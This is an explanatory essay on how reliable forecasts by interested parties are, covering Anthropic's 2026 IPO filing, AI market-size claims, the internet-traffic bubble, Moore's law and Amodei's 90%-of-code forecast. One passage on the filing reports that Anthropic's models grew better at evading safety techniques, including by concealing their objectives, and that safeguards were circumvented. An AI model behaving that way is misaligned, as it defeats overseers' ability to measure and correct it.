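The SEC also does not vouch for the contents of a prospectus. Its staff review the draft and ask questions, but the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and it is a crime to tell investors otherwise.

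### Penalties for false claims about AI

In March 2024, the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers over false claims about AI. Delphia, a Toronto firm, said between 2019 and 2023 that its machine learning used clients' data to pick promising companies before other investors noticed them. According to the SEC, it had no such capability. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised AI-driven forecasts, but could support neither claim. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, and neither admitted or denied the findings.

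In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold restaurants an AI system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but the SEC found that the vast majority of orders needed human help. Presto had also failed for a time to disclose that it was using another company's technology. Presto agreed not to break the law again and paid no penalty, partly because of its poor finances.

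Legal filings can contain false claims. Delphia and Presto made some of theirs in documents filed with the SEC. The penalties were small, and a fine of $225,000 several years later may not deter a company that can raise millions by exaggerating, although a large company that goes public on a false claim could owe far more to the people who bought its shares.

In all three cases, the SEC could compare a claim with what the company had at the time. If Presto had said only that it expected AI to replace drive-through workers within ten years, counting the orders would not have been enough, and the SEC would have had to show that Presto did not believe the forecast or had misled investors about its reasons for it.

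### What Anthropic told investors about risk

Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026, amended it a week later, and went public in November. Readers can compare the filing fairly directly with what the company's leaders say elsewhere.

Anthropic told investors that sufficiently advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers built or ran them without appropriate safeguards, a concern it said people had raised inside and outside the company (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). The statement includes no probability or date. Amodei has been more specific in public, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

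After a close reading of Anthropic's IPO filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it plays the danger down "quite a lot" (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company wants to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible. Many news reports gave the opposite impression because the risk section fills more than 90 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. That length is weak evidence either way, since companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, as Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

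If something goes wrong that the prospectus did not mention, buyers can say the company hid it. Adding a warning carries little risk by comparison, so a company may list dangers that its leaders consider remote. Anthropic was willing to put the warning about humanity in front of investors, but readers can't tell from it whether the company's leaders think the chance is 1% or 25%. Section 11 could do little to keep that estimate accurate, since it compensates shareholders for a fall in the share price, which would hardly matter after a catastrophe of that size.

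Risk factors are more informative when a company admits that a problem has already occurred. Courts have allowed investors to sue companies that described a problem as only a possibility after it had occurred, so lawyers choose verb tenses carefully. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". According to Nolan, it also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. A chief executive trying to win customers would have little reason to volunteer this information.

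The same is true of some of the commercial disclosures. Fried (2026) reports in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* that 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking Anthropic's rules or terms of service. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue. Many customers pay only for what they use, while Anthropic must make minimum payments for computing power for years, whether or not it uses that power. Someone would want to know these facts before believing a forecast of the company's growth.

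### Self-improving AI in the filing and in interviews

Anthropic's leaders have often discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. In May 2026, co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay published in June, warned that full self-improvement might make it more likely that people lose control of AI. A timeline in the essay dated "closing the loop" only as "20XX?". As evidence of a trend toward self-improvement, the essay reported that engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). That figure measures activity, and progress may not have increased by the same factor.

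In the S-1, self-improvement is also a business plan. Mowshowitz considers "closing the loop" the core of the plan and says Anthropic warned that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. The plan is compatible with Anthropic's call for a pause in June, since Mowshowitz also found that the company would not slow frontier development alone and wanted the whole industry to slow down together. But someone who read only the essay might not have realised how much the company expected to depend on the process it was warning about.

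The amendment of 2 November went further, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). In it, Anthropic added that its internal estimates "indicate that we may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of safety rules. Meeting the definition would trigger extra precautions.

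The filing's "imminently" and Clark's 2028 refer to different events, so "imminently" isn't necessarily the bolder claim. Anthropic could meet its definition if AI greatly sped up research, even if people still chose the experiments and ran the training, and no model had trained its successor. Clark's forecast is also easier to score because it has an event, a deadline and a probability, though people will argue about "fully". The filing uses "may" and "imminently", and Anthropic would judge for itself whether it had met the definition.

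So the legal setting made the forecast better grounded but vaguer. Anthropic had reason to make sure that the internal estimates existed and supported the forecast, because what they contain is a matter of present fact. It also had reason to choose wording that no outcome could easily contradict, whereas Clark was freer to name a year when speaking to reporters.

### What the accounts added on growth

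A company preparing an IPO has to be careful about how it discusses the offering. When Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft in June, it announced only that it had done so, that it had not set a price, and that the offering would depend on market conditions. The company cited Rule 135, which lets companies announce a planned offering if they keep to a short list of facts.

Anthropic had been less reserved about its sales. According to the newsletter article *Show Your Work*, it announced what it called run-rate revenue of $14 billion in February 2026, $30 billion in April and $47 billion in late May. A run rate scales revenue from a short recent period up to a year, so it makes a fast-growing company's sales look better and assumes that customers who pay by usage will keep using the product.

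The filed accounts provide a check on earlier figures. Rijo gives second-quarter revenue as $11.6 billion, or about $46 billion annualized, which is close to the May figure. Before the quarter ended, The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* cited a projection of $10.9 billion in revenue and $559 million in operating profit. Both were too low, and the actual operating profit was $974 million. In this case, the figures circulating before the filing were not inflated. Anthropic may have been more restrained because it knew it would soon have to publish accounts.

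The accounts also showed a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, which the company attributed mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Revenue growth slowed from about 144% between the first and second quarters to about 47% between the second and third, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. The company also gave an "adjusted" operating margin of 15% for the quarter, which leaves out share-based pay and the donation charges, while the ordinary margin was minus 3%. Both figures are accurate, but a reader who remembers only the adjusted one will think the quarter was profitable.

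The October version also did not give a total for Anthropic's commitments to buy and lease computing power, and commentators worked out their own. An investor whom Fried quotes put the total at $637 billion, and Mowshowitz put it at roughly $800 billion. A week later, the amendment gave a total of about $895 billion, including deals signed after September.

Even complete accounts can't show how fast a company will grow. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates the return for someone who buys Anthropic at a $2 trillion valuation, under two assumptions about growth. If the third quarter's slowdown continues, revenue next year is about $82 billion, and the buyer earns between 2.2% and 4.5% a year over a decade, less than a US government bond would pay. If revenue grows at the slowest of eight rates Cape Fear measured from the filing, it reaches about $193 billion, and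 the buyer earns between 11.4% and 13.9% a year. Both calculations start from the same filed numbers and assume very strong growth in later years as well. The seven quarters of results don't show which is closer to what will happen.

A roadshow, the pitch a company makes to investors just before its shares go on sale, falls between a filing and an interview. Willison (2026) extracted a transcript from Anthropic's roadshow video and found business information that the company had not released before. For example, co-founder Tom Brown said that Anthropic trains and runs Claude on all four major families of AI chips. A roadshow is promotional, but buyers can sue over false facts in it, so a claim like Brown's deserves more trust than a similar boast at a conference.

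### How a company's market reaches $30 trillion

The S-1 is promotional too. In its introduction, Anthropic wrote that it believes AI will "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", and that this change will be greater than those brought by industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet. Altman made a weaker version of this comparison to the G20 ministers. The S-1 carries legal liability, but that adds little reliability here, because the sentence begins with "We believe" and is as hard to test as Altman's version.

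Companies going public often estimate a total addressable market, the revenue they could earn in a year if they won every possible customer. The simplest method is to multiply the number of possible customers by what each would pay in a year. Suppose a start-up sells accounting software for $1,000 a year, and two million firms could use it. Its addressable market is $2 billion. If the start-up instead says that its software does the accountant's job, it can count the $60,000 a year that each firm spends on accountants. The market becomes $120 billion, though the product and its price are the same.

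The figures have grown quickly. Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, traces the escalation:

| Company | Claimed or reported market | What it counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uber, 2019 | $6 trillion | Travel in every personal car and on all public transport |
| SpaceX, 2026 | $28.5 trillion | Figure given to investors before its listing |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Over $30 trillion | All the work that AI models could do |

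The Anthropic figure differs from the others because it comes from a press report. Two months before the public filing, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company was likely to give investors this figure. The report is evidence of how Anthropic and its bankers were thinking, but it is not a substitute for the prospectus, and Section 11 does not apply to it.

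The number is so large because it counts human labour instead of spending on software. The venture capitalist Alex Brunicki told Fortune (2026) that if Claude does a piece of work from start to finish, the market is "essentially the labor market for that work output". Fried quotes the analyst Ben Bajarin, who puts annual spending on enterprise software by businesses outside China at almost $1.5 trillion, about a twentieth of the reported figure. According to Dina, all 191 technology companies in a broad index of American shares together had revenue of $2.4 trillion last year.

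Counting labour can make sense if AI replaces it, but the assumption about price is weak. If competition between AI companies cut what each firm pays for accounting from $60,000 a year to $6,000, the $120 billion market in the example would shrink to $12 billion, even if AI did all the work.

A company that publishes an estimate of its market's size is not forecasting that it will earn that much, so the estimate is hard to challenge in court. Uber's revenue in 2024 was about $44 billion, less than 1% of the $6 trillion market it had described five years earlier. The gap shows how little the estimate told investors about Uber's future sales, but not that the estimate was false.

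### Two statements from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind gave two accounts of AI's role in its research within about two months. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had been rising at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

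*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published on 29 November, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains. Here the term meant AI helping to build its successors, a much weaker condition than a model training its successor alone.

The two statements can both be true. Suppose the index rises by 10 points every six months, and at first people's ideas account for all 10. Later the easy ideas run out, so people account for 6 points and AI for 4. AI is now a major factor in the gains, yet the index is rising no faster than before. AI's contribution may also have grown during the autumn, after DeepMind collected the data for its report.

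The two accounts are harder to reconcile on what caused the recent gains. DeepMind had attributed its best result to computing power and investment, while Kavukcuoglu gave AI a large share of the credit. All of these could have contributed, but neither account, as reported, contains a breakdown of how much each did.

Google had something to gain from each statement. Politicians were discussing bans on self-improving AI that autumn, so a report of steady progress under human supervision was reassuring. The interview about faster releases gave Google a chance to present itself as pulling ahead of other labs. The legal form of the statements doesn't help much in deciding which to trust, since neither was part of an IPO and phrases like "major factor" are too vague to litigate. The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements, although they were DeepMind's own. A better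 test would give some of the lab's research teams the latest models and others only last year's, and compare how much each group improves the next system.

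## How did promoters' forecasts about earlier technologies turn out?

Promoters' forecasts about earlier technologies range from nearly right to wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. Forecasters with nothing to sell have also made large errors, some by expecting far too little. The best-known cases can show how a bad forecast starts and why it lasts, but not how common bad forecasts are, because people mostly remember forecasts that turned out strikingly well or badly.

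### Internet traffic "doubling every 100 days"

In April 1998, *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a US Commerce Department report by Margherio, Henry and colleagues, said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. It attributed the figure to UUNET, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom that ran one of the largest internet backbones, the long-distance lines that connect local networks.

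Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold in a year, since a year contains 3.65 such periods and 2^3.65 is about 12.5. Over four years it grows about 25,000-fold, compared with 16-fold for traffic that doubles once a year.

In October 1998, Coffman and Odlyzko, two researchers at AT&T's laboratories, estimated in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* that traffic was actually doubling about once a year. Carriers kept their traffic figures private, so the two used public information. About 20 million American accounts were each online by modem for 25 hours a month, downloading about 5,000 bits a second. That comes to roughly 1,000 terabytes a month (a terabyte is a trillion bytes). Because offices had more computers than homes, they expected total traffic to be at least 2,000 terabytes a month.

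They also looked at the public exchange points where networks hand traffic to one another, which carried about 1,200 terabytes a month. They estimated that half of all backbone traffic stayed inside one company's network and that 40% of the rest crossed at private exchanges. That left 30% of all backbone traffic for the public points, which implied a total of about 4,000 terabytes a month. Figures from the carrier MCI, combined with its likely market share, implied a total between 2,500 and 3,700 terabytes.

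The 30% share could easily be wrong, but an error would affect the estimated growth rate less than the estimated total. If the true share was 15% in both 1996 and 1997, the total was twice the estimate in both years and grew just as fast. If the share shrank, the total grew faster than estimated, and Coffman and Odlyzko allowed for that possibility.

Odlyzko (2002) later extended the estimates. The right-hand column of the table starts from the same 1996 figure and applies UUNET's rate.

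| December | Estimated US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | If traffic had doubled every 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

Even without later traffic data, anyone could have checked the popular claim that Internet traffic was doubling every three months. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* applies that rate to the 15 terabytes a month that the backbone carried at the end of 1994. By the end of 2000, each of the world's roughly 500 million users would have needed about 1.5 million bits a second, around the clock. Most of them had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

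Coffman and Odlyzko also forecast that data would overtake voice calls on American long-distance networks around 2002. By the end of that year most analysts thought it had, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*. But the two researchers saw no reason for traffic growth to slow within a decade, which was too optimistic, since it had already dipped to about 85% in 2002. They weren't fully independent either, because their employer, AT&T, competed with WorldCom.

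### How the claim spread

UUNET's figure was about right for 1995 and 1996, when web browsers brought in millions of new users and filled pages with pictures, and traffic grew roughly 100-fold in two years. WorldCom made the claim in a press release in February 1997, just as growth was slowing. The same year, the technology company Inktomi published a paper in which UUNET's chief scientist, Michael O'Dell, estimated that traffic was doubling every 100 days.

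The Commerce Department took the claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days from Inktomi's paper, which used no data from after 1996. The department's report credited the claim to UUNET on page 8 but stated it as fact on page 2. The Associated Press then repeated it in newspapers, adding "the government said". In 2002, Dreazen reviewed the reports of the Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for the *Wall Street Journal* article *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, and found that WorldCom was their only source. A reader who saw the claim in a newspaper, a government report and a company paper might have counted three sources.

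The claim that internet usage was doubling every three months lasted for years. In September 2000, UUNET's chief operating officer told the *Washington Post* that usage had grown at that rate for five years. That autumn the head of Level 3, which was building a fibre network, used the claim to persuade financial analysts that the supply of fibre could not keep up with demand. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the FCC, repeated the claim in a book.

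UUNET's staff seem to have switched from measuring traffic to measuring capacity, the amount their lines could carry. Odlyzko (2010) found that nearly all of UUNET's claims from 1998 to 2000 were about capacity. In an email in late 2000, O'Dell wrote that capacity was growing eightfold a year while traffic only doubled. WorldCom later said the 100-day figure had meant capacity all along. Vint Cerf, a WorldCom senior vice president, called the figure "an honest characterization" of the demand UUNET was seeing. The telecom analyst Scott Cleland, whom Smith (2003) interviewed for *The Wall Street Fix*, thought WorldCom knew that people were wrong about traffic and chose not to correct them. O'Dell's email doesn't prove Cleland's charge, but it shows that O'Dell, who made the original estimate, had the right growth rate by then.

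### What companies built on it

More than a dozen companies built networks for the expected traffic. They spent about $30 billion on 90 million miles of fibre-optic cable, according to NYU Stern. By 2002, only 2.7% of the installed fibre was in use, the price of bandwidth had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the previous two years, and most long-haul data carriers had filed for bankruptcy protection. The combined value of 14 telecom companies that Cleland's firm followed rose from about $100 billion in 1996 to $1.4 trillion in 2000, then fell below $200 billion.

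The 2.7% figure overstates the waste. Digging a trench costs far more than the fibre laid in it, so it makes sense for carriers to lay plenty of spare fibre. Even so, traffic filled only 5% to 15% of the capacity that carriers had fully equipped, according to an estimate quoted in Laser Focus World.

The traffic claim was one of several causes. About 40 companies ran backbones, many of them along the same routes, and WorldCom was committing accounting fraud. Cleland also blamed bankers, auditors and company boards. Kevin Werbach, a former FCC official, told Dreazen that nobody had forced these companies to build so many redundant networks.

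### Why better figures didn't stop it

Anyone who looked could find better figures. Coffman and Odlyzko had published theirs in 1998, and consulting firms such as Ovum also put growth closer to a doubling each year. But these estimates rested on indirect evidence, and an outsider could reasonably think UUNET was in a better position to know.

In 2010 Andrew Odlyzko asked a mailing list of network engineers what they had believed during the boom. According to his summary of the replies, *off-topic*, those at large internet providers had been sure by the late 1990s that the claim was false. They could see how much traffic UUNET exchanged with them and hear from suppliers how much equipment it was buying. Few said so in public. Managers at Genuity, another provider, decided that contradicting the claim would make customers suspect it was losing market share. Other engineers did not want to embarrass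 a colleague in front of outsiders, or found the claim useful when asking their bosses for money.

At the end of 2000, Odlyzko met the managers of AT&T's own internet service, who had been telling customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. He persuaded them that it was only doubling. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold, so the company was gaining market share, though its managers had thought it was losing share. Many of them seemed disappointed, partly because the story of falling behind had helped them get more resources. Converge Digest reported that AT&T later accused WorldCom of fraud over the same traffic figures.

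Even investors who doubted WorldCom had reason to hold its shares. Cleland pointed out that a fund manager who sold would trail competitors for as long as the price kept rising, while one who held on would lose money along with everyone else if it fell.

The engineers gave their accounts from memory a decade later, and some of the accounts conflict. Two people on the list remembered O'Dell claiming a doubling every nine months, a claim Odlyzko has never found in any document. But if the accounts are broadly right, the silence of well-informed people was poor evidence that they agreed.

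### The Railway Mania

Odlyzko sees a similar failure in the British Railway Mania of the 1840s, which lasted about five years. He estimates that spending on construction, land and legal fees, as a share of the economy, was equivalent to $4 trillion to $5 trillion in the United States today. Almost all of it came from individual investors, including Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters. Odlyzko (2010) argues in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that they invested despite having trustworthy figures showing there would not be enough demand for the new lines.

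The railway mania left Britain with a wasteful network, though Odlyzko (2016) doubts that the government would have planned a better one, since hardly anyone at the time understood the mistakes behind it. In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Harford (2025) asked Odlyzko, and William Quinn and John Turner, who have written a history of bubbles, about the common view that the mania at least gave Britain its railways, and found them "less sanguine". Shareholders who relied on a promoter's profit forecast could lose a great deal even when the same promoter was right that trains would change Britain.

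*This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) shows that an earlier railway mania, in the 1830s, was also wildly speculative but made money for its investors. Investors ten years later therefore had some excuse, since anyone who warned them against railway shares was arguing against a recent success. Some economic historians also reject the idea of a collective hallucination, because dividends, growth and risk explain the share prices of the 1840s fairly well. That would make the investors more rational, but it would not change how much demand there was for the new lines.

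### "Too cheap to meter"

On 16 September 1954, Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a dinner of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". Atomic Insights' *Too Cheap to Meter* quotes the full sentence, in which he also expected an end to great famines, safe high-speed travel and a much longer human lifespan. The electricity forecast became the nuclear industry's best-known broken promise, as American homes still have electricity meters.

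Strauss knew of early research on fusion, which joins atoms instead of splitting them, and some of his defenders think he was referring to that. But he used the phrase on other occasions when he was clearly talking about ordinary fission plants, according to This Day in Quotes' *Too cheap to meter*. Wellock, in *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, concludes that Strauss did mean fission but was speaking for himself. Just beforehand, Strauss had said that a serious government body "ought not to indulge in predictions" but that he would make a few as a private person. A former member of his commission later said that nobody took the remark very seriously.

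That defence helps the commission more than it helps Strauss. His audience had come to hear the head of the agency in charge of atomic energy, and a short disclaimer could not change that. He also had access to much less optimistic estimates. In 1951 C. G. Suits, the research director of General Electric, had said that nuclear plants would produce "expensive power, not cheap power as the public has been led to believe". His statement is especially useful evidence because General Electric stood to gain from nuclear power and later sold reactors. Makhijani, a critic of the industry, says several government and corporate studies had also concluded by 1954 that nuclear power would be expensive.

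The forecast that electricity would be "too cheap to meter" would have been hard to judge even at the time. "Our children" sets a deadline at least several decades away, and electricity could become too cheap to meter without being free if reading the meter cost more than the power was worth.

### An insider who was nearly right

Gordon Moore had a stake in computer chips when he forecast their progress in 1965. He ran research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, and three years later he co-founded Intel. In Moore (1965), *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, he predicted that by 1975 the chips with the lowest cost per component would hold 65,000 components. He based this on a line through just five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The line showed the number of components doubling every year, and ten more doublings from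 about 64 gave him 65,000.

The number of components on a chip doubled nine times in those ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*. Chips in 1975 therefore had only about half the components Moore had predicted, but his error in the growth rate was small, since the number grew by about 87% a year instead of 100%. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) reviewed the record and slowed his forecast to a doubling about every two years. Over ten years, that change reduces the predicted growth from a factor of 1,024 to a factor of 32.

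The slower pace lasted for more than 40 years, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*, but Mollick (2006) finds the praise for Moore's law as a stable guide hard to square with its actual performance. Chipmakers came to treat the forecast as a goal, according to Live Science's *Computer scientist lays out 'Moore's law'*. This may have helped it come true.

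Moore and UUNET's executives both based their forecasts on a short run of fast growth. Moore said exactly what he was counting and gave a year for his forecast. He was confident about only the next ten years and called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain". When growth slowed, he revised the rate. UUNET's executives kept quoting the old rate for more than three years after traffic growth had slowed, and switched from traffic to capacity without making the change clear.

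### Independent forecasters who expected too little solar power

Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017) reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments and does not sell solar panels, projected in its outlooks from 2002 to 2010 that the world would add between 1 and 5 gigawatts of solar power in 2015. The actual figure was 50. Unearthed belongs to Greenpeace, which campaigns for renewable energy and had an interest in embarrassing the agency, but others have found the same pattern. Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* reports that the IEA expected solar capacity to grow by 16% to 32% a year between 1998 and 2010, when it grew by 38% on average. Growth of 38% a year multiplies capacity by 25 in ten years, while half that rate multiplies it by about 6.

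The IEA replies that these were scenarios showing where existing policies would lead, not forecasts. That is a fair defence of any one scenario, since governments later adopted new policies, but it is weaker for a long series that erred in the same direction. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the agency raised its starting point every year to match the latest installations, then drew a roughly flat line from there.

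Policy also can't explain the low solar figures in the agency's 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions, which assumed very ambitious action. Solar installations in that scenario peak at 657 gigawatts a year in 2040. The world installed about 593 gigawatts in 2024, according to pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025). The scenario describes one route to net zero, not the most solar power anyone could build, but it left very little room for annual installations to grow after 2024.

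Advocates' forecasts were closer than the IEA's. Greenpeace published the most optimistic scenarios of 2007 to 2010, and even those were too low. Someone who trusted the IEA over Greenpeace because Greenpeace had a cause would have been further from the truth. The IEA has since changed its view, and in *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV* it expects solar to provide about 80% of the growth in renewable capacity over five years.

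### Measuring the effect of a stake

Single cases can't show whether a stake made a forecast worse, because nobody knows what the same person would have said without it. Share recommendations allow a better test. When a company goes public, an investment bank called the underwriter sells its shares, and that bank's analysts may then advise investors to buy them. Analysts at other banks also make recommendations about newly listed companies, but they have less to gain from any one of them.

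*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) studied American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Shares recommended by underwriters' analysts did worse than those recommended by unaffiliated analysts, whether measured before the recommendation, when it came out, or afterwards.

The weaker response on the day suggests that investors already trusted underwriters' analysts less. But those shares also lagged later, which would not be expected if investors had fully allowed for the bias from the start. Michaely and Womack conclude that the market did not recognise the full extent of the bias.

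Another possible explanation is that a company chooses the bank whose analysts already think most highly of it. The analysts would then be sincere, but the company would have picked the ones most likely to be too optimistic. O'Brien, McNichols and Lin tried to address this in 2005 by looking at how quickly analysts changed their minds. Analysts whose banks had business with a company were slower to downgrade its shares, which is hard to explain by the company's choice of bank alone.

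During the telecom boom, Jack Grubman, an analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, had close ties to the companies he covered and attended WorldCom's board meetings. In April 1998, shortly after Level 3 sold shares to the public, he recommended the company and wrote that however much bandwidth existed, "it will get used". Level 3's shares had lost more than 95% of their value by 2002. Michaely and Womack's result makes it more plausible that Grubman's ties affected his advice, but it doesn't show by how much. Their result also comes from share tips, which investors can check within a year or two. A stake might distort a twenty-year forecast about a technology more, since the forecaster has less reason to fear being proved wrong.

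### Why famous failures don't give a failure rate

The internet claim, the Railway Mania and Strauss's phrase are famous for going wrong, Moore's forecast is famous for being right, and the solar scenarios drew attention because critics noticed their errors. None of these examples came from a random sample of forecasts, so we can't use them to estimate how often promoters are wrong.

Suppose promoters make 1,000 forecasts and 300 fail badly. If writers later write about one in ten of the failures and one in a hundred of the successes, readers will hear about 30 failures and 7 successes. They will conclude that about four in five such forecasts fail, when three in ten do.

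To count fairly how many forecasts came true, researchers have to list them without regard to the outcomes, for example by taking every dated prediction that carmakers made about self-driving cars in a particular year, and then check each one. They have done something like this with forecasts of passenger numbers for new roads and railways. For most technologies nobody has kept such a list, and the forecasts that came true without attracting much attention are the hardest to find afterwards.

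## How have AI leaders' predictions turned out?

AI leaders have often predicted the technology's direction correctly but expected progress too soon, though some of their forecasts have proved too cautious. This impression is based only on the best-known cases, because nobody has kept a full list. The case with the most evidence is Dario Amodei's March 2025 forecast that AI would soon write nearly all software.

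### "90 percent of the code"

On 10 March 2025, an interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked Amodei what AI would do to jobs. He replied that AI was making the most progress in programming, and that we were not far from a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months," and said that in twelve months AI might be writing essentially all of it. He still expected programmers to decide what an app should do, how it should work with other code and whether its design was secure, according to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025), so he was not forecasting that 90 percent of programmers would be out of work by September.

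It was still a bold forecast. In February 2025, when Anthropic launched its programming tool Claude Code, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's production codebase, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. (To merge code is to add it to the shared version that colleagues build on.)

The six-month forecast period ended on 10 September. A few days earlier, reporters at the technology news site The Information asked Claude to assess the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but other figures from outside the AI labs were also far below 90%. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive said AI wrote about 30% of his company's code,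 and a study published in *Science* in January 2026 found that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions from the United States on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports both figures.

Amodei defended the forecast. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and that people had thought him wrong because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said this was the case on many teams, but "not uniformly". Journalists mostly reported the "absolutely true" claim.

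Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined these statements that month in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He concluded that AI wrote around 90% of merged code on a minority of Anthropic's teams and about half across the company. Outsiders can't check his estimate because it relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. But Amodei's own range started at 70%, so it didn't clearly support the 90% figure either.

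### Whose code, and what counts as code

Amodei did not say whose code he meant, or how anyone should count it. The verdict depends on both.

| What the forecast covers | Estimated AI share, September–October 2025 | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All code, everywhere | About 40% | Missed |
| Code in production, everywhere | 20–25% | Missed |
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% | Missed |
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | About 90% | Roughly met |
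| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Closer to 90% than 50% | Unclear |

The top row uses the most natural reading of "the code", and on that reading the forecast missed by a wide margin. Greenblatt judged it on Anthropic alone, which he called a charitable interpretation. A commenter on a list of AI predictions compiled by the researcher Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicata) disagreed, suggesting that AI might write a larger share of the code at companies doing routine work, where most programs resemble older ones. The Microsoft and GitHub figures are evidence against this, but they also reflect how slowly people elsewhere took up the tools.

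The last row shows how much the result depends on what counts as "code". An engineer might ask Claude for a ten-line script to rename some files, run it and delete it. If such scripts count, AI's share rises sharply, but Greenblatt thought most listeners would picture something closer to merged lines. Taylor marked the forecast "False in the relevant sense" and argued that the number of lines was the wrong thing to measure, while a commenter replied that lines were probably what Amodei meant. People were choosing the criterion while they judged the forecast, which makes it easy to pick one that gives the verdict they want.

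### When Claude passed 90%

Anthropic's share kept rising after the deadline.

| Month | Claude's or AI's share at Anthropic | What the figure counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | Low single digits | Code merged into production |
| October 2025 | About 50% | Merged code, as Greenblatt estimated it |
| January 2026 | 70–90% | Company-wide, according to a spokesperson |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Code merged into production |
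| September 2026 | Over 90% | "Contributions" to the company's code |

The January figure came with two others that don't match it. Nolan reports that Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated. Then, in Patel's early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said of his 90% forecast, "That happened, at least at some places," and named Anthropic as one of them. He did not say when it had happened, and he thought he had made the forecast eight or nine months earlier, when it had been more than ten.

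The September figure comes from Anthropic's prospectus, where a false statement of fact could be costly, so it deserves more trust than a remark in an interview. But it is less precise than it looks. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that Anthropic did not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The company also did not say how much of the code went into use without human corrections, and it warned investors that no outside party had verified several of its operating metrics.

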